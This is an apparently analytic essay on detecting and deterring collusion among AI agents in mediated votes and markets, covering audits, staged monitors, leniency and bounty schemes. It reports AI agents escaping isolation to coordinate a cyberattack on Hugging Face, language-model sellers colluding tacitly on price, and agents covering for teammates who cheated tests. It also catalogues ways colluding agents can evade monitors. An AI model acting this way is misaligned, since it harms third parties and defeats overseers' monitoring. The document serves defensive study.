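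Audits use up resources, whereas fines only transfer money. The operator could use the fines to pay every pair 3.3 per session, whether or not the monitor flags it. Honest pairs would then break even on average, and side deals would be no more attractive than before, since colluding pairs would receive the same payment.

The deal between A and B lowers the total by 30, so spending 2 per session on audits is worthwhile for the group only if more than one session in 15 would otherwise contain such a deal. If the rate were one in 20, the group as a whole would do better without the monitor, though C, who loses 60 each time, might still want it.

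### Why a monitor stops looking

If the agents behave, each audit costs 4 and finds nothing, so the operator is tempted to stop auditing. Once it stops, side deals become profitable again. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes a general version. The inspector prefers to inspect only if the other side violates the rules, and the other side prefers to comply only if the inspector inspects. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium both sides randomize.

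Suppose each side deal costs the operator 40 unless the monitor catches it, and the operator doesn't keep the fines. With a fine of 133.3, the operator audits half of all sessions in equilibrium, which makes A and B indifferent between honesty and a side deal. They make side deals in 20% of sessions. At that rate, the operator is indifferent between auditing and not auditing, because an audit costs 4 and saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4, where 0.5 is the chance that an audit catches a side deal. The operator loses an average of 8 per session, including the cost of audits.

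In this equilibrium, a larger fine would let the operator audit less but wouldn't reduce the number of side deals, because the violation rate depends on the operator's own costs and benefits. If an audit cost 1 instead of 4, the rate would fall to 5%.

The operator does better if it announces the audit rate and commits to it. Von Stengel shows that an inspector who can do this chooses the same rate as before, but the other side now complies. A and B are indifferent at exactly one half, so a careful operator would audit slightly more often. The operator's loss falls from 8 per session to 2, the cost of the audits, while A and B are no worse off. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) find that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party still complies when the announced procedure can raise false alarms.

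The agents have to believe the announcement. Von Stengel's inspector uses a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds others can verify. A mediator could publish the hash of a secret random number before the session and have each agent contribute a number after voting. The combined numbers would determine whether an audit takes place. The agents can't predict the result when they vote, but can check it afterwards. They also need evidence that the monitor carried out the audit properly, and planted side deals can help provide it.

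A fixed budget of audits also causes a problem if the other side can count them, as it can in von Stengel's main model, where the inspector has fewer inspections than periods. With one inspection, three periods, and a penalty equal to what a violation would have earned, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. If it hasn't used the inspection, it inspects in the second with probability 1/3, and in the third for certain. Even when the inspector can commit to this schedule, the other side complies only until the inspection is used, then commits whatever violations are still worthwhile. An operator with a fixed budget should therefore hide which sessions it has audited until the last session is over, which is easier when a program reads logs than when a team visits a nuclear plant.

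An operator that keeps the fines would make money by auditing every session, even the honest ones. At a fine of 133.3, auditing an honest session costs 4 and brings in an average of 6.7 in wrongful fines. Somebody else should therefore receive the fines.

### Auditing only the votes that matter

Instead of auditing at random, a monitor can base the decision to audit on what the agents did. Economists have studied this kind of audit since Robert Townsend's 1979 paper on "costly state verification". In the standard example, a borrower knows how much its business earned, and the lender can find out only by paying for an inspection. The contract sets a fixed repayment, and the lender inspects only if the borrower says it can't pay in full. The lender then takes whatever the business earned. The borrower therefore gains nothing by falsely claiming that it can't pay, and the lender saves the cost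 of inspection in good years.

*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) applies this idea to a group that decides whether to carry out a project. Agents report how much they value it, and a principal can check a report at a cost. Under the best scheme, the principal adds up the reports, adjusted for the cost of checking, and checks a report only if it was decisive. In the three-agent vote, Y won by two votes to one, so A's and B's votes were decisive and C's was not. If the vote had been unanimous, the principal would have checked nobody.

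A coalition can get around this rule by buying one more vote than it needs. If Y needs five votes out of nine and the coalition has six, no single member is decisive, so the monitor should also check whether a small group jointly decided the result. The model also assumes that a check reveals the agent's true value, while an audit of A's vote gives only an imperfect flag. The operator still has to commit to checking, because when the scheme works, every agent it checks turns out to be truthful and it has little reason to continue.

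Conditional audits need more information than random ones. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) observes that an effective audit scheme typically requires either detailed knowledge of the agents or the power to punish them heavily. An operator that doesn't know the agents' values and can't collect a large fine therefore typically can't audit them effectively.

An operator that can estimate the possible gains can set audit rates by risk. At a fine of 133.3, a session in which no coalition could gain more than 6 needs an audit rate of 10%. If four sessions in five are like this and the rest need the usual 50%, the average audit cost falls from 2 to 0.72. However, A and B could split one large deal across several sessions that look unimportant.

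### A cheap screen before a costly review

The monitor can also run a cheap test on every session and review only those that fail it. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) gives the average cost of such a two-stage check as

cost of the screen + cost of the review × share of cases that go to review.

In its example, the screen costs 1 and the review 2.7. If the screen settles 80% of cases, the average cost is 1.54, which is 43% less than reviewing every case.

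Suppose a screen for side deals costs 0.2 per session and flags 80% of side deals and 10% of honest pairs. The detector from the earlier examples, which costs 4, then reviews the flagged sessions. If the two stages make independent errors, together they catch 40% of side deals and wrongly flag 0.5% of honest pairs.

| Arrangement | Smallest combined fine | Monitoring cost per honest session | Average wrongful fine |
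|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit of every session | 66.7 | 4.00 | 3.3 |
| Random audit of half the sessions | 133.3 | 2.00 | 3.3 |
| Screen, then review, with independent errors | 75.9 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| Screen, then review, with shared errors | 85.7 | 0.60 | 4.3 |

The last row is the worst case, in which every honest pair that the review would wrongly flag also fails the screen. Since both stages use the same record, the true figure is probably between the last two rows. The staged check takes few resources either way, but it protects honest pairs from being wrongly flagged only if the review uses new evidence.

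If A and B learn to pass the screen, nobody will ever review their sessions. To guard against this, the operator can send a random 5% of passing sessions to review, which adds 0.18 to the average cost. The operator could also use these reviews to estimate how much the screen misses, though with so few reviews this might take a long time.

### What model-based monitors cost

A language-model monitor costs money for every token, or piece of a word, that it reads or writes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a formula that shows how much this cost depends on the monitor's design. In a negotiation with 100 messages of 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads the record once at the end reads 20,000 tokens, while one that re-reads the whole record after each new message reads 1,010,000, about 50 times as many. A monitor that reasons step by step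 before each verdict can also write 10 to 100 times as many tokens.

Having a monitor read earlier messages as well as the latest one can be worthwhile. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on conversations in which a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. With one open model and false alarms capped at 10%, a monitor given only the agent's latest message caught 78% of these attacks, while one also given the earlier messages caught 94%. Side deals are a different problem, but a monitor may also need to compare several messages to detect them.

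The monitor's size also matters. On the same attacks, a model with 2 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 27 billion (0.90 versus 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing). When the harmful instruction was hidden in an email or other outside text, the small model fell to 0.81 while the large one scored 0.98. So a cheap model may screen well for one kind of misconduct but poorly for another.

Developers already use staged monitors for other purposes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work in which a probe on a model's activations screened for misuse and a language model reviewed what the probe flagged. The combination kept most of the language model's accuracy and used little more compute than the probe alone. Anthropic checks its coding agent's actions before they take effect, using a classifier with two stages. The classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no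 decision with a single token, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

According to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, a secondary source, this pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests. It missed nine (17%) of only 52 actions in which the agent had gone too far. Even with a 0.4% chance of wrongly flagging each message, independently of the others, a monitor would have a 33% chance of raising at least one false flag in a 100-message negotiation.

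Staff time may be the tighter limit. Pramod and colleagues base the acceptable number of false alarms on how many cases people can review. At 1,000 sessions a day, a 10% false-alarm rate means reviewing about 100 honest sessions daily. Some of their monitors couldn't keep the rate down to 10% at any setting, because they gave the highest possible suspicion score to more than 10% of harmless conversations.

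A monitor that runs during the negotiation can stop a deal before it takes effect, but it may interrupt too early. In the tests with divided tasks, the best monitor on that open model raised its first flag after the agent's first harmful step and before the harm was complete in only about half of the attacks. Most of the mistimed flags came too early. For a vote, it would be simpler to wait until all votes are in and hold back only the results of flagged sessions for review. If a review takes a day and the screen flags 10% of honest sessions, the other 90% are not delayed.

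### Paying agents to watch one another

Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a way to monitor without fines or a budget for inspectors. Their example is a website where agents post content that has to follow certain rules. The agents pay for access with tokens and earn tokens by finding violations:

1. An agent that wants to post pays one token to another agent, which the system picks at random.
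2. Agents that hold fewer than a threshold number of tokens volunteer to check the post, and the system picks one at random.
3. If the post breaks the rules, the system discards it, and a randomly chosen agent pays the checker 1/b tokens, where b is the share of posts that break the rules. If the post is fine, the checker gets nothing.

If one post in five breaks the rules, the reward for catching one is five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, enough for one post. Agents are willing to check because they need tokens to post. New agents start with none, so an agent can't avoid its share of the checking by leaving and rejoining under another name. But if agents have too many tokens, nobody volunteers to check, and if they have too few, they can't post.

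Alechina and colleagues prove that monitoring can catch every bad post in a large group of patient agents if agents break the rules only by accident. As in the inspection game, monitoring can't be perfect when agents break the rules on purpose. If checkers caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. Checkers would then gain nothing by checking, so they would only claim to have checked, and submitting bad posts would become worthwhile again.

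The scheme can still keep deliberate violations as rare as its designer likes. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one 2. If the system sends half of all posts for checking after their authors submit them, a bad post is worth 1 on average, the same as a good one. The designer chooses a tolerated rate of violations, say 1%, and sets the reward at 100 tokens. The system then checks more often if violations rise above 1% and less often if they fall below it. Some violations have to remain, or the checkers would have no income.

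Alechina and colleagues also simulated the scheme to see whether the tokens would keep circulating. With 1,000 agents, an average of two tokens each and a threshold of five, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the theoretical prediction over a million rounds. When the tokens were very unevenly distributed at the start, the distribution still came close to the prediction within about five rounds per agent. With 100 agents, the largest deviation was ten times as great, which Alechina and colleagues think may be tolerable. The simulations didn't test detection, because in the model a checker always recognizes a bad post and can prove it with little effort.

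That assumption is the main obstacle to using the scheme against side deals. A's vote for Y does not prove a side deal in the way that a copyrighted picture proves a violation. The scheme also needs many agents, and in a negotiation among three, only C could check on A and B. A large platform could have agents from other negotiations do the checking. But A and B could pay those agents through channels outside the system, and Alechina and colleagues' result that no coalition can profit assumes that agents have no such channels. They note that agents able to lend one another tokens could avoid some of the checking.

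### Privacy and coalitions that never form

Outside checkers would also read C's offers, and some of them might work for C's competitors. Staged monitoring reduces this exposure if the screen runs on attested hardware and people read only the flagged sessions. Random audits expose fewer sessions than full audits, but an agent can't know in advance which of its sessions will be audited, so it may hold back information in all of them.

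Agents that worry about being watched can also choose not to participate. *Audited Auctions* (2026) models audits that take place after the goods are allocated. These audits affect the result mainly by changing who takes part, much as an entry fee would. In the model, this is useful because the designer can make participation less attractive to bidders who would harm others. A monitor that often mistakes honest pairs for colluders makes participation less attractive to honest agents too.

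The same thing can happen to coalitions within a negotiation. Suppose A and C want to talk privately about an improved version of X, and private talks raise the detector's false positive rate from 5% to 20%. With half of the sessions audited and a fine of 133.3, their expected wrongful fine rises from 3.3 to 13.3, so they will talk only if they expect to gain more than 10. If the improvement would have been worth 8 to them and 15 to B, they won't talk, and the group loses 23 without any record of the loss.

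Refusing a side deal may not be safe either. Pramod and colleagues cut their harmful conversations short by having the agent refuse the first harmful step. With most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. If monitors of negotiations behave similarly, A could come under suspicion even after turning B down.

The operator can reduce these losses by exempting coalitions that their members declare before the vote. A declaration could name the members and the subject without revealing every message, and the operator could audit its accuracy later. To find out how many coalitions the monitoring still discourages, the operator could randomly assign sessions to different announced audit rates and compare how many coalitions the agents declare at each rate.

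## Rewarding agents who report a side deal

A monitor has to work from outward signs such as A's change of vote, however often it audits. A and B know the price and the terms, and either could reveal the deal in a single message. Competition authorities try to get cartel members to report each other by offering leniency, which means a reduced fine or no fine. The first member to report usually gets the best terms, so each has to worry that another will report first.

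### What A and B stand to gain by reporting

If A says nothing before the vote, the monitor's probability p of detecting the deal is only 0.10. B pays 25, which gives each of them a gain of 15. The fine is 66.7 each, far less than the combined 400 needed to deter a deal this hard to detect.

Suppose the operator exempts the first agent to report and halves both fines if A and B report at the same moment. The vote stands either way. The table shows what A and B can each expect from the deal after fines. An honest agent would expect −1.7 because of the occasional wrongful fine.

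| Choices | Fine only | No fine for the first to report | No fine and a reward of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 8.3 each | 8.3 each | 8.3 each |
| Only A reports | −51.7 each | A 15, B −51.7 | A 45, B −51.7 |
| Both report | −51.7 each | −18.3 each | −18.3 each |

With a fine alone, reporting hurts the reporter too, so both agents stay silent and gain from the deal. With the exemption, reporting raises A's result from 8.3 to 15 if B stays silent, and cuts A's loss from 51.7 to 18.3 if B reports. B faces the same choice, so both report. If they foresee this, they won't make the deal, even though the monitor is no better than before.

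The exemption has to cover almost the whole fine. A member that stays silent expects to pay only 6.7, a tenth of the fine, so if reporting still left it paying half the fine, it would do better to keep quiet.

Silence can survive if A and B expect to deal again. Each gains 10 more per session from a silent deal than from honesty. By reporting, A avoids an expected fine of 6.7 but loses B as a partner. If d is again the chance that another session follows, and the deal would survive a fine, silence remains an equilibrium when

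10 × d/(1 − d) ≥ 6.7, or d ≥ 40%.

A reward of 30 raises the right-hand side to 36.7, so d must be at least 79%. The reward therefore matters most for agents that meet often.

A reward can also be too large. A and B could make the deal, have A report it, and share the reward. Together they would gain 30 from the deal, pay B's fine of 66.7 and collect the reward, so any reward above about 36.7 would leave them better off than an honest pair. If A received all of B's fine, the two would keep their full gain of 30, as if there were no penalty.

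### How leniency can help a coalition

The economic theory of leniency in antitrust began with a 2003 article by Motta and Polo, and it includes warnings as well as support. One warning is that leniency reduces the penalty colluders expect. If the operator exempted everyone who reported, A and B would both report and keep 15 each. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) point out in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* that a policy this generous could produce many reports and convictions while encouraging more cartels.

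Members can also threaten to report each other. Suppose B pays in advance, which tempts A to keep the 25 and vote for X anyway. If B can report at no cost to itself, it can threaten A with a fine of 66.7 for cheating, and A will probably vote as agreed. Leniency then gives A and B a way to enforce their secret deal, which they lacked before. Giancarlo Spagnolo, an economist who later worked on the experiments with Bigoni, described this use of reports in 2000.

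However, A can report the deal at the moment it cheats, before B knows, and so keep the 25 and pay no fine. In later work, Spagnolo calls this the "protection from fines" effect, and it makes the deal less stable. Which effect is stronger depends largely on timing. B can punish A if the mediator accepts reports only after announcing the votes, but A can betray B safely if the mediator accepts secret reports before the count.

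Bigoni and colleagues tested both kinds of report with 390 people in Stockholm and Rome. Each person ran a firm in a market with one competitor and chose a price from 0 to 12. Each firm earned 100 per period if both charged 3, the price theory predicts under competition, and 180 if both charged 9. If one firm cut its price to 7 while the other stayed at 9, it earned 296 and the other earned 20.

Two firms formed a cartel whenever both agreed to discuss prices. One version of the game had no enforcement. In the others, an undetected cartel had a 10% chance of discovery in each period, and discovery meant a fine of 200 for each member. Members could report in secret before they saw each other's prices, or openly afterwards. Under leniency, a lone reporter paid nothing. Under the reward rule, it also received the other firm's fine of 200. If both reported, each paid half the fine.

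| Outcome | No enforcement | Fine only | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a cartel, average per period | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels reported by a member, per period | Not possible | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Members who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |

Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but, if anything, raised the average price. When only their partner had undercut, members reported the partner in 29% of cases, even though they had to pay the full fine themselves. The threat of being reported held cartels together. When the researchers removed the option to report in a further test in Rome, the average cartel price fell from 5.03 to 3.55. People also punished cheats when they met a new partner every period and had nothing to gain from punishing, so anger seems to explain more of the punishment than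 strategy does.

Under leniency, 70% of the cartel members who undercut their partner secretly reported the cartel at the same time. Fewer people formed cartels, but those who did were more loyal, perhaps because they had learned that betrayal led to a long price war. The average price was about the same as with no enforcement.

Rewards broke up almost every cartel. Members reported 118 of the 120 cartels in their first period, and most seem to have joined to cheat their partner and collect the reward. No pair took turns reporting, although a pair that did so would have paid nothing on balance. Bigoni and colleagues describe the resulting prices as competitive, but the price of 3.97 is well above the theoretical competitive price of 3.

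These people had at least 20 periods to learn what their partners would do. In an earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, groups of three played only once, and rewards did not reduce cartel formation. Agents that negotiate once may therefore respond less to a reward than the payoff table suggests, unless they can work out in advance that their partner will report.

The evidence from real markets is mixed, partly because nobody can count undetected cartels. Bigoni and colleagues cite a study by Miller that found that the 1993 changes to American leniency policy increased detection and deterrence. A similar study by Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced its program in 1996. Both studies infer deterrence from the cartels that authorities found, and neither shows what happened to prices.

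### An intermediary that agents want to inform

To get leniency, agents must confess to something forbidden. Leitner (2012), in *Inducing Agents to Report Hidden Trades*, shows how a central party can, without fining anyone, get agents to report lawful contracts they could easily hide.

In his model, agents insure one another against running short of cash. Each agent needs only one such contract but can secretly sign many, spend its money, and default on all of them when payment is due. To prevent this, an intermediary limits how many contracts each agent may have. It counts only the contracts that agents report, and it announces who has reached the limit.

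In a simplified example, an honest agent earns 10, while an agent that plans to default earns 4 per contract. Defaulting on two contracts brings in only 8, but defaulting on three brings in 12, so the limit should be two. A reports its contract with B to protect itself, because B can then sign only one more and earns more by paying than by defaulting. If A doesn't report it, B can sign two others and will default on all three, including A's.

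A limit of three is too loose, because B would default even if A reported, so A wouldn't sign. A limit of one is too strict to keep agents reporting. An unreported contract would let B reach only two contracts, which is too few to make default worthwhile, so A and B could safely hide their contract and save the small cost of reporting.

The intermediary also has to withhold some of what it learns, so Leitner's intermediary announces only which agents have reached the limit. In equilibrium, every agent signs one contract although the limit is two. If the intermediary published the exact numbers, anyone approached by an agent that already had a contract would suspect a planned default and refuse. No agent could then get a second reported contract, so the limit would in effect be one and agents could again hide contracts safely.

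The scheme is collusion-proof because a defaulting agent harms its accomplice along with everyone else. If A and B agree to hide their contract, each becomes more likely to default on the other, so neither can trust the agreement. Leitner contrasts this situation with a team of workers who deceive their employer and share what they take.

The vote is more like the case of the workers, because C bears the loss and secrecy doesn't expose A or B to any new danger. The scheme would help only if A could sell the same vote twice, to B and then to C. If the mediator enforced recorded promises and rejected conflicting ones, B would have a reason to record its purchase. But C might then see the offer and outbid it, so B would record the deal only if it feared A reselling the vote more than it feared C outbidding it.

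### Whether language-model agents report one another

Leniency gives A a reason to report only if A thinks B might choose differently. If A and B are copies of one model and reason in the same way, A can expect B to make the same choice. That rules out the outcomes in which only one reports. Joint silence gives each agent 8.3 and joint reporting gives each −18.3, so both do better by staying silent.

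More generous terms for joint reporting wouldn't solve this. Two such copies would choose to report only if each lost less by reporting than the 6.7 they expect to be fined for staying silent. But then each would keep more than 8.3 from the deal, which is more than they would get by being honest. For agents whose choices always match, the operator has to rely on the fine and the monitor. In practice, A and B would have different instructions and stakes, so their choices would probably match less closely.

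Rewards that appeal to self-interest may have little effect on agents that are loyal to each other, and an incident in July 2026 gives some reason for concern about such loyalty. OpenAI was running agents separately on a cybersecurity test, but many of them found a way to exchange messages and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack quickly joined it. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments for the group that put their own tasks at risk.

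Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the others. He cautions against generalizing too far, because agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easier to recruit than most. Since misconduct can spread among copies of a model, he recommends monitors from a different model family. The same precaution would make sense for agents that an operator hopes will report one another.

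In other experiments, some agents reported misconduct without any reward. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents from seven models into teams of three and gave each agent a programming task with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. A scripted fourth teammate either admitted to cheating, said it had left the test failing and reported the problem, or stayed silent. The researchers told half of the teams that a human auditor would review their chat.

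In teams where one agent had confessed to cheating, 31.0% of agents who knew about the auditor mentioned the cheating in their final report, compared with 29.0% of those who had not been told. The choice of model made far more difference than knowing about the auditor. The two Claude models reported their teammate in 87% to 97% of cases, and the other five did so in 0% to 20%. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, which used staged cases of misconduct, also found wide variation between model families.

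An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will report just because another model did. These agents also had less reason to stay silent than A or B would, since they didn't know the cheater and had no share in its gains. Reporting may still discourage other agents from cheating. When the scripted teammate said it had reported the faulty test, 55.7% of agents cheated, compared with 62.9% when it was silent.

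Asking agents directly may sometimes be enough to reveal a side deal. In an exploratory test with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono had an auditor question agents that had been approving each other's work without the required log. They had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work this way, yet none of them covered for its partner, and they told the auditor that the log hadn't arrived. A mediator could ask every agent after the vote whether it had made any private agreement. This takes very little effort, though an agent instructed to hide a deal may well lie.

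Rewards, like fines, should apply to the companies that deploy A and B, because they can instruct their agents to report side deals. Each company then has to worry that the other has told its agent to report. If a single company runs both agents, neither leniency nor rewards can turn one against the other.

### False accusations and bounty hunting

Paying for reports also gives agents a reason to invent them. C might accuse A and B after an ordinary defeat to collect the reward or overturn the vote. A language model can write a plausible accusation in seconds and forge a conversation to support it. Idowu and colleagues suggest a "bounty pool" for agents that flag suspicious behavior in others, which would attract reports based on guesses as well as those based on knowledge.

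The mediator can reject forged messages by accepting only those signed with the accused agent's key. But A and B probably wouldn't sign the terms of a secret deal, so this rule would also exclude many true reports. Liu and colleagues check a report against what the agents do afterwards. In the three-agent vote, C could submit a sealed report before the count, predicting that A will switch from X to Y. If only 10% of honest agents make that switch, a false accuser's prediction would come true one time in ten.

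The prediction must concern something the accuser doesn't control. If A reports that B has bought its vote, A can make the report look true by voting for Y. A later payment of 25 from B would be better evidence, if the operator can trace it.

Liu and colleagues also require the accuser to pay a deposit, which it loses if the manager rejects the report. Suppose a lie has a 10% chance of success and the reward is 30. The lie then earns 3 on average before subtracting lost deposits, so any deposit above 3.3 makes it unprofitable. If a successful report also overturns the vote, C would regain 60 as well, so the deposit must be more than 10. An agent that knows of a real deal and has a 60% chance of proving it would still gain from reporting at any deposit below 45. A deposit of 15 would therefore discourage both kinds of lie without discouraging the honest report, as long as the witness can afford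 it.

Agents might also create an offence to collect the reward. A could suggest a side deal to B and then report it, much as people in the reward experiment formed cartels to betray them. Fear of this may stop B from accepting any deal, but the reward also lets A profit from tempting an agent that would otherwise stay honest. American leniency policy excludes ringleaders. In a preliminary test of that rule, Bigoni and colleagues found no loss of deterrence, although prices rose. To apply the rule to software agents, the operator would need evidence of who made the first offer.

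It could avoid part of the problem by paying agents to report offers they have refused. B's offer could give A a net gain of at most 30, so a reward of 30 for reporting the offer would match that gain without any risk of a fine. Liu and colleagues pay nothing for a report that arrives after the harm has occurred, which gives witnesses a reason to report early.

Reporters may also need protection from retaliation. Liu and colleagues warn that colluding agents may hold deposits from one another and keep the deposit of any member that reports. In the payoff table, A gains 36.7 by reporting a silent B when there is a reward, so a deposit of 37 with a third party would be enough to deter A from reporting. To prevent this, their scheme uses ring signatures, which prove that a message came from some member of a group without revealing which one, and pays the reward to an anonymous address.

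Exempting the reporter from the fine would identify it, because it would be the only member that didn't pay. The operator could instead fine both A and B 66.7 and send 96.7 to the anonymous address, which leaves the reporter with the same net reward of 30. This protects a member of a large coalition. It achieves little in a coalition of two, because B knows that A reported the deal if B didn't and nobody else knew about it.

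## How agents may avoid detection

If A and B each fear an audit, a fine or being reported by the other, they can give up their side deal or try to leave less evidence of it. Each way of leaving less evidence breaks one of the assumptions that connect a side deal to the record.

| Way of avoiding detection | Assumption it breaks | What remains in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement through an unrecorded channel | The mediator carries every message | Offers, votes and the outcome |
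| Agreement before or after the session | The record covers the whole time in which the agents deal | Patterns across many sessions |
| Messages whose meaning is clear only to the partners | A monitor can prove what a message means | The full message |
| Tacit coordination | There is an agreement to find | The outcome |
| Several names, or re-entry under a new name | Each name belongs to one lasting agent | Names that act alike |
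| Gains spread over many small acts | A side deal produces at least one conspicuous act | Small departures that add up |

Most of the evidence comes from construction tenders and simulated markets, where the victims are customers, who can't vote or make a counteroffer as C can.

### Deals made outside the record

An operator can close every communication channel it knows about and still miss one that agents can use. Wijk and colleagues report that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

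If A and B make their deal on such a channel, A's switch to Y is still in the record, and the monitor can weigh it as before. The operator can also reduce the memory and tools that agents share. Idowu and colleagues warn that this hinders legitimate cooperation and may make it harder for agents to report collusion. When each company hosts its own agent, the operator can't close outside channels.

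Agents can also settle everything before the session starts. Road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino did this from 1999 to 2005. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) describes weekly meetings at which the firms chose a winner for each new tender, after which the others bid higher. A written agreement required them to consider each firm's current workload and its distance from the site. No firm received money for losing, but a firm that broke the agreement risked losing its supply of asphalt.

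Imhof and colleagues applied Bajari and Ye's two tests, conditional independence and exchangeability, to 103 pairs of cartel firms, and 42% of the pairs passed both. In the year after the cartel collapsed, they could apply both tests to 26 pairs, and half of those passed both. Pairs therefore failed at least one test almost as often when competing (50%) as when colluding (58%), though the later sample is small.

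One paper concludes that a bidding cartel deliberately mimicked competition. But the cartel may simply have been maximizing its profit, which is highest when each job goes to the firm with the lowest costs. Either way, the bids followed costs, as they would under competition.

The cartel also distorted the standard for a normal price. While it lasted, bids were close to or above the official engineers' estimates. After it ended, the lowest bids were about 30 percentage points below the estimates, apparently because the engineers had come to treat cartel prices as normal. A monitor that learns what honest voting looks like from past sessions will likewise mistake collusion for honest voting if A and B have colluded from the start.

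One countermeasure is to shuffle the groups, for example by drawing three agents at random from ten for each session. A session that includes A then has only a 2 in 9 chance of including B. At a price of 25, B now has a reason to keep its promise only if the chance of another session is at least 88%, up from 62.5% without shuffling. However, honest partners also lose the benefit of knowing each other, and many negotiations have parties that nobody can swap, such as a landlord and a tenant.

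The operator can also make each company sign a statement that it has made no private agreement. Idowu and colleagues describe similar certificates in procurement. These cost very little, but they don't stop anyone from talking. They become useful only when somebody finds evidence of contact, because a prosecutor can then charge the bidder with making a false statement.

### Messages that a monitor can't prove

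A doesn't need proof to act on a private understanding. Suppose B says something that makes A think B may pay it 25 after the vote. If A votes for Y, it gains 15 if B pays and loses 10 if B doesn't, so A does better to vote for Y if it thinks the payment is more than 40% likely. A monitor that fined agents whenever it was 40% sure of a side deal could be wrong more often than right.

*Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents with a hidden goal had to find each other on a public channel. At a 5% false-positive rate, 31 of 36 monitor configurations missed more than half of the successful contacts.

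The operator could replace free text with fixed forms for proposals and votes. This would leave less room for hints, but it would also stop B from giving A honest reasons to prefer Y. If the protocol keeps free text, the messages at least stay in the record, where the monitor can reread them if a payment turns up later.

### Coordination without an agreement

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published a simulation of two sellers, each a simple program that learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. The programs couldn't communicate, yet they charged more than competing firms would. If one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and then both returned to the high price. Other researchers have since argued that some such results arise because the programs stop exploring too early.

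Language models can also collude tacitly, without a long training period. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found this behavior using a model with only 7 billion parameters, in an experiment designed to start the sellers near the competitive price.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far language-model sellers priced above the competitive level. Sellers told to value long-run profit charged 22% more in groups of two and 36% more in groups of three, but only 11% more in groups of four and 3% more in groups of five. With two sellers, the increase fell to 10% when one was told to value only immediate profit, and to 7% when one couldn't see the other's past prices.

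Those results suggest that tacit coordination breaks down in larger groups, but this seems to depend on the model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers that could see one another's prices. When all four ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competition. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 24% for a DeepSeek model and zero for GPT-5-nano. Mixing the models made no significant difference on average.

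Whether agents keep prices high also depends on how companies set them up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they set a price every period and saw the full history of their rival's prices. Agents that received only summaries of their own results, and updated their pricing once every 25 or 50 periods, moved toward competitive prices when they played each other. Certifying the model alone would therefore miss part of the risk, and Bichler and colleagues say auditors also need to examine how companies deploy it.

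A mediator could send agents summaries instead of individual votes. This would make it harder for B to see which favors to return, but it would also leave C with less information to defend itself.

Closing private channels still helps. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded significantly more when they could write to one another.

#### Why a ban on agreements isn't enough

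Lee notes that antitrust law generally requires an agreement. If A votes for Y only because B tends to return favors, neither has promised anything, so a ban on agreements doesn't apply. Rewards for reporting don't help either, because there is no deal to report.

The operator could tell agents not to coordinate, but the evidence on whether this works conflicts. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments with GPT-5-mini, an instruction not to collude changed the average price of two sellers from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, but they ran each condition only five times. The written prohibition in *Institutional AI* made little difference. Keppo and colleagues also point out that a company may have no reason to give its agent such an instruction, and that outsiders can't easily check whether it did.

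A rule about outcomes can cover tacit coordination because it applies regardless of how the outcome came about. The sanctions in *Institutional AI* worked this way, since they depended on how the firms divided the market.

The designer has to choose carefully which outcome to penalize. Lee's GPT-5-nano sellers earned no collusive profit because they raised prices above even the monopoly level. That market would have met a limit on profits, although its customers paid the most. It's also easy to punish the wrong seller. In Lee's mixed markets, a fine on the seller that pushed prices up the most would have fallen on Gemini, which earned less than Claude and DeepSeek. Those two charged slightly less and took more of the sales.

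The operator could limit how often the same agent loses alone. For example, once A and B have outvoted C in seven of twelve votes, the next decision could have to be unanimous. If all three agents were equally likely to favor either option in each vote, C would lose this often in only about one of every 70 series of twelve votes. But A and B may have similar interests, in which case the rule would give C an undeserved veto. If the suspicion of a side deal is wrong, a veto does less damage than a fine, but it can still block a good decision.

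### False names and fresh starts

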